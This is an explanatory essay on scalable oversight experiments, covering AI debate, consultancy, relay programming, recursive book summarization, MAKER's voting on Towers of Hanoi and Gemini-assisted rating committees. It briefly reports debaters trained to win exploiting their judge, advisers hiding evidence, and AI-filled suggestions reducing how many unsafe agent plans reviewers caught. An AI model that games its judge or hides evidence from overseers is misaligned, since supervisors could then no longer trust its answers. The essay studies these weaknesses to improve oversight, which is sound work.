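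Experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps a judge who has less information than the debaters. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 test, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. When two AI debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

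Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues compared human debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and compared judges who read a debate with judges who answered without one.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
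|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | people | no help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | weaker AI models | no help | 48% | 76% |

These are large gains, and they fit the idea that an opponent makes a dishonest adviser less dangerous, because the opponent can quote relevant evidence that the adviser hides from the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in the human consultancies happened because the adviser hid such evidence.

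But the debaters' advantage came largely from having a text that the judge lacked. A short quotation could often settle a dispute, which makes these questions much better suited to debate than the physics problems. In another study from 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

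Training the debaters to win is a harder test, because it rewards them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A research update from July 2026, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports both more accurate proposals and exploitation of the judge. Researchers can separate the two when they have an answer key. A funding decision has no answer key, so they could measure how often the debaters persuaded the judge but not how often she was right to be persuaded.

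## Whole tasks done in pieces: experiments and organizations

The judge in a debate usually has to settle only one disputed point. In other experiments, people or AI systems have carried out an entire task in pieces. Someone has to divide the work, others do the parts, and the parts have to add up to a finished answer.

### Programmers in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming problems in relay. Each person worked on a problem for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a window for code, then passed everything to someone new. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Solvers can check their answers on the website immediately. Ought estimated that a volunteer working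 alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

In the figures Ought first published, 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours on 40 problems. They had solved four.

Most problems got little time, so the result is less clearly a failure than it looks. The volunteers took 281 turns, about seven turns or 70 minutes per problem, and 15 problems got fewer than five turns. One person working for the same time might also have failed to solve many of the 36 unsolved problems. Ought never rigorously compared relay with working alone, and some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems under any conditions, so it concluded only that relay was probably less efficient.

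The relay went best when a problem was quick to understand or the notes included a next step that someone could do without understanding the rest. One group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Other players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it.

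The shorter the turns, the larger the share of time spent catching up. If a newcomer needs r minutes to catch up and a turn lasts T minutes, a problem that requires W minutes of useful work takes W/(T − r) turns. With W = 60 and r = 8, ten-minute turns leave two useful minutes each, so the group needs 30 turns, or five hours. Half-hour turns leave 22 useful minutes each, so three people can finish in an hour and a half.

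Bugs were even harder to handle, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain had 41 players, and an error in a single line of code was still there at the end.

Iterated amplification doesn't need the relay to be very efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten assistants working together do even 10% better than one, their answers are still useful for training. The group should therefore be compared with one person working for ten minutes, who could rarely solve a problem meant to take at least 20. By that standard, four solutions are mildly encouraging. But according to a second-hand account from one participant, chains often ended when a strong programmer ignored the notes and solved the problem in a single turn. If the four solutions came about that way, they don't show that splitting the work helped.

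Relay players could read everything their predecessors had written, so the experiment tested short turns more than isolated pieces. Around the same time, Ought ran a stricter test with seven to ten participants per session from OpenAI and similar organizations. They answered reading questions from a US college entrance exam by splitting them into a tree of subquestions. In most sessions, each person saw one subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions, but Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and time. Overall, working in pieces struck Ought as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

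### Splits that researchers designed

Christiano and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their 2018 experiment by writing the splits themselves. One of their five puzzles concerns a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. If σ(x) is the place where the item at x ends up after one shuffle, the AI system has to find σᵏ(x), its place after k shuffles. The split uses the rule

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

The system splits the question of where an item ends up after 40 shuffles into two subquestions: where it is after 20, and where an item starting from there ends up after 20 more. Two correct subanswers always give the correct answer, so combining them takes no judgment. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This makes the method attractive for supervision, because people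 could write thousands of examples but not millions.

Christiano and colleagues sketched how to compare two designs for a public transit system. They divided the comparison into usefulness, cost and possible problems, then divided cost into construction, maintenance, disruption and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks to accept. They hoped an AI system could learn these from people, but their experiment didn't test that.

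The first large test on material that people care about came three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, and the program joined the summaries for the model to summarize again, until one summary remained. The people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text it condensed. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

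Wu and colleagues then tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir begins with his election in 2008 and leaves out his childhood and marriage, which the best human summary covers.

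Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one stage to the next, much as the doubts did in the Iraq estimate. Someone who checked only one stage could therefore see a fairly good summary even when the summary of the whole book was worse.

Some errors come from splitting the task. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. A model that saw only that passage wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such mistakes by giving the model its summaries of earlier passages, but these leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. Models can now read an entire novel at once, but a supervisor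 who doesn't have time to read it still needs the task split.

### Finding a split by trial and error

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved the way it split the task of answering questions about scientific papers into steps. The developers began with a simple split, ran it on papers for which they knew the correct answers, looked for the step that failed, improved that step and tried again. For medical trials, the first version picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. The table shows accuracy on papers the developers had set aside for testing.

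| Question | Answers tested | First split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |

Accuracy on general questions about papers in language technology rose from 38% to 69%.

In all 14 trials that the first version of the program classified wrongly, it had missed the passage that most clearly mentioned a placebo. The developers tried two remedies. One copied their own reasoning by listing the groups of patients in the trial and asking whether any of them had received a placebo. The other checked each paragraph separately for signs of a placebo, then combined the answers. Logs of the program's work showed that almost all the improvement came from checking each paragraph.

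Some splits made results worse. For the question about following the treatment, the developers added a step to review the selected paragraphs and remove unneeded ones. Accuracy fell from 61% to 54%, though few people would have objected to the step from its description alone.

A crude rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first question, answering only about two fewer papers correctly than the best split. It got only 10% on the second, because describing a placebo requires information from several parts of a paper. A large gain from splitting may therefore only mean that the starting method was poor, so it helps to also test a very simple alternative.

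Correct answers to the pieces also don't guarantee a correct answer to the whole. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press and others that tested language models on questions that require combining several facts. Even when the models answered every subquestion correctly, they got about 40% of the full questions wrong. They made fewer of these errors when they reasoned step by step. These questions had definite answers, whereas a funding decision leaves much more to the final step of combining the pieces.

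### A million moves without a mistake

The longest task that anyone in this literature has completed in pieces is the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. The reasoning models available in 2025 solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

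Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the version with 20 disks using MAKER, a system that asks a language model for one move at a time. Each request contains the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability

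1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With k = 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used, voting selects the wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9%. MAKER finished without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model.

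Voting is practical only if the pieces are small. If the model planned 10,000 moves at a time, it would get a whole block right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so MAKER would need a very large number of attempts before three answers agreed.

Voting also requires that errors rarely coincide. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's reasoning sometimes broke down and it produced a very long or badly formatted answer. When they kept such answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than expected by chance. MAKER therefore discards these answers and generates new ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

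Meyerson and colleagues suggest that extreme splitting could let AI systems solve problems on the scale of organizations and societies. The puzzle is weak evidence for that, because it avoids nearly every difficulty people face in splitting a judgment. The position of the disks provides all the context needed for each move, and the researchers supplied a strategy that determines the one correct move for each position. The moves only have to be played in order, and a simple program can check the result. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well models carry out a plan, and that finding a good split automatically is still an open question.

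*LEAD* (2026) tests several methods, including a similar one without voting, on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, in which a player swaps two rows of n checkers in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In that puzzle too, the next move depends only on the board. By contrast, someone deciding whether to fund a project has no board that shows everything relevant.

### When the model fills in the pieces

When Shi and colleagues had Gemini share subtasks with human raters, committees became slightly more accurate overall but caught fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini answered each subtask several times. If its answers agreed, it counted as confident and filled in that answer, which the raters could change. The gain in accuracy came entirely from items that Gemini got right on its own.

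| Gemini's answer alone | Share of items | Committees without help | Committees with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.4% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Wrong | 36.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Without help, committees were right and Gemini was wrong on 13.2% of all items. With subtasks, that share fell to about 8%. Those are the items where people add the most for a developer who already has Gemini's answers, so the subtasks made the committees much less useful as a check, even though the committees' accuracy rose slightly.

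Gemini's measure of confidence may explain part of this. Agreement among repeated answers works for MAKER because a model probably won't repeat a random slip. But if a model misunderstands a question in the same way every time, its answers will still agree. Gemini would then treat the wrong answer as confident and fill it in, and a person would see it only as a suggestion to review.

The effect also varied by task. Committees with subtasks did more than 30 percentage points better on questions about bias and fairness. When they judged detailed plans for AI agents, they did better on the safe plans but missed 15.1% of the unsafe ones, compared with 10.3% without help.

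Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so the raters in the two conditions may have differed for reasons unrelated to the method. This seriously limits what can be concluded from the two-point overall gain, but it explains the rest of the pattern less convincingly, because better or worse raters would probably have moved in the same direction on both kinds of items. Deference to Gemini would explain the difference between the two kinds of items. An experiment could test whether the splitting or the suggestions caused the harm by assigning raters at random and showing some of them the same subtasks with no answers filled in.

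### What companies show

Critics of splitting say that anyone who has worked in an office with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. They expect that a business owner who was also a lawyer would write a better contract than an owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows the law, working together. Similarly, they think a product designer who can program will usually do better than a designer working with a programmer.

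They add that finding many problems that split well wouldn't be enough. Solving a large problem by splitting it repeatedly requires handling every subproblem, so a single one that nobody can split could make the plan fail.

Defenders reply that companies achieve things no individual could. One notes that nearly every start-up that sells for over $100 million has more than 100 employees. The critics answer that a company may hire people because it is already successful, and that Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. They also point out that 100 people bring 100 times as many working hours as one person. Splitting requires that those people can succeed when each does only a small part.

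That last point is right, and it weakens the evidence on both sides, because neither the contracts nor the start-ups involve people who check isolated pieces. The owner and the lawyer can talk for as long as they like, but they have difficulty because each has knowledge the other would take years to learn. The critics' claim about how well they do rests on experience rather than measurement. Employees of a start-up share plans, attend the same meetings and have managers who follow the whole project.

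One engineer reported that the ten people on his team had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. He worked on algorithms, lasers and customers' requirements himself, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. He was sure the project would have collapsed if 100 people had each spent a tenth of the time on it. His team is evidence that groups can outperform individuals, but also that they may need shared context to do so.

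Production lines and markets are much closer to what supervisors want, and the critics accept that they split work successfully. A factory that makes screws needs only the specification, and the buyer can measure the screws without visiting the factory. But this works because someone who understood the product wrote the specification, and because a screw either fits or doesn't.

A more interesting reply is that copies of an AI system would avoid many of the problems of human organizations. Christiano and colleagues note that copies trained only to answer their own questions have no careers to advance or conflicting preferences to manage. They can also wait for each other's results, so the work doesn't have to be divisible into parts that can be done at the same time. Developers would have to work out good procedures only once, whereas a company has to teach them to every new employee.

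Common goals remove only part of the difficulty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other completely, but still spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow, because they couldn't easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else. So they put a price on risk. Each person estimated the chance that an activity would infect them and paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. People could then decide for themselves. The judgment became easy to split once a single number summarized how each person's choice affected the others. Nobody has suggested a similar number for the ways research programmes affect one another.

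Critics also worry that the claims that reach the top of a very large tree may be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true, because honest workers pass on the claims that persuade them. Both sides seem to agree that regular experiments would help, since a persuasive claim is easier to drop once it fails a test. The worry is therefore most serious for judgments that nobody can test.

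A single unsplittable subproblem doesn't necessarily defeat the plan, because a supervisor doesn't need to split everything into ten-minute tasks. A subproblem that won't split can be left whole if a competent expert can judge it. The plan fails only if the answer depends on a subproblem that can't be split and is too hard for any person or trusted tool to judge whole. Judging how relevant an experiment is to a future AI system may be one such subproblem.

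### Known splits and testable answers

These results depended largely on whether someone knew a good way to split the task before it began, and whether the people running the work could test the final answer.

| Attempt | Good split known beforehand? | Test of the final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | Yes | Exact | Learned almost as fast as with correct answers |
| Towers of Hanoi | Yes | Exact | No errors in over a million moves |
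| Book summaries | Partly, by length of text | Ratings by people who read the book | Usually much worse than human summaries |
| Questions about papers | No, found by repeated testing | Known answers | Large gains |
| Relay programming | No | Exact | 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Safety items split by Gemini | No | Known answers | Slight gain overall, fewer of Gemini's errors caught |

The clearest successes had both a known way to split the task and a way to test the answers. Reppert and colleagues' work suggests that a test can partly make up for not knowing how to split the task, because developers can keep changing the split until the answers improve, but this takes many similar questions. The relay players could also test their answers, but a failed test showed only that something was wrong. Working one after another in ten-minute turns, they had little chance to find out what.

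Every experiment in the table has at least one of the two features. Researchers can't report whether splitting worked unless they can tell whether the final answer is right, so the experiments on record will tend to use tasks unlike the judgments that supervisors most want to split. Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews came closer to those judgments, since no formula can determine what a reviewer meant, but an expert who had read the whole review could still supply the answer.

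The book experiment suggests a way to study less convenient cases, such as research proposals. Nobody had an answer key for a good summary, but the two people who read each book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. Researchers could pay several experts to study each proposal for weeks, then compare their conclusions with those of people who had checked only the pieces. This would show whether splitting can match careful expert judgment, but the comparison would tell us little if the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.
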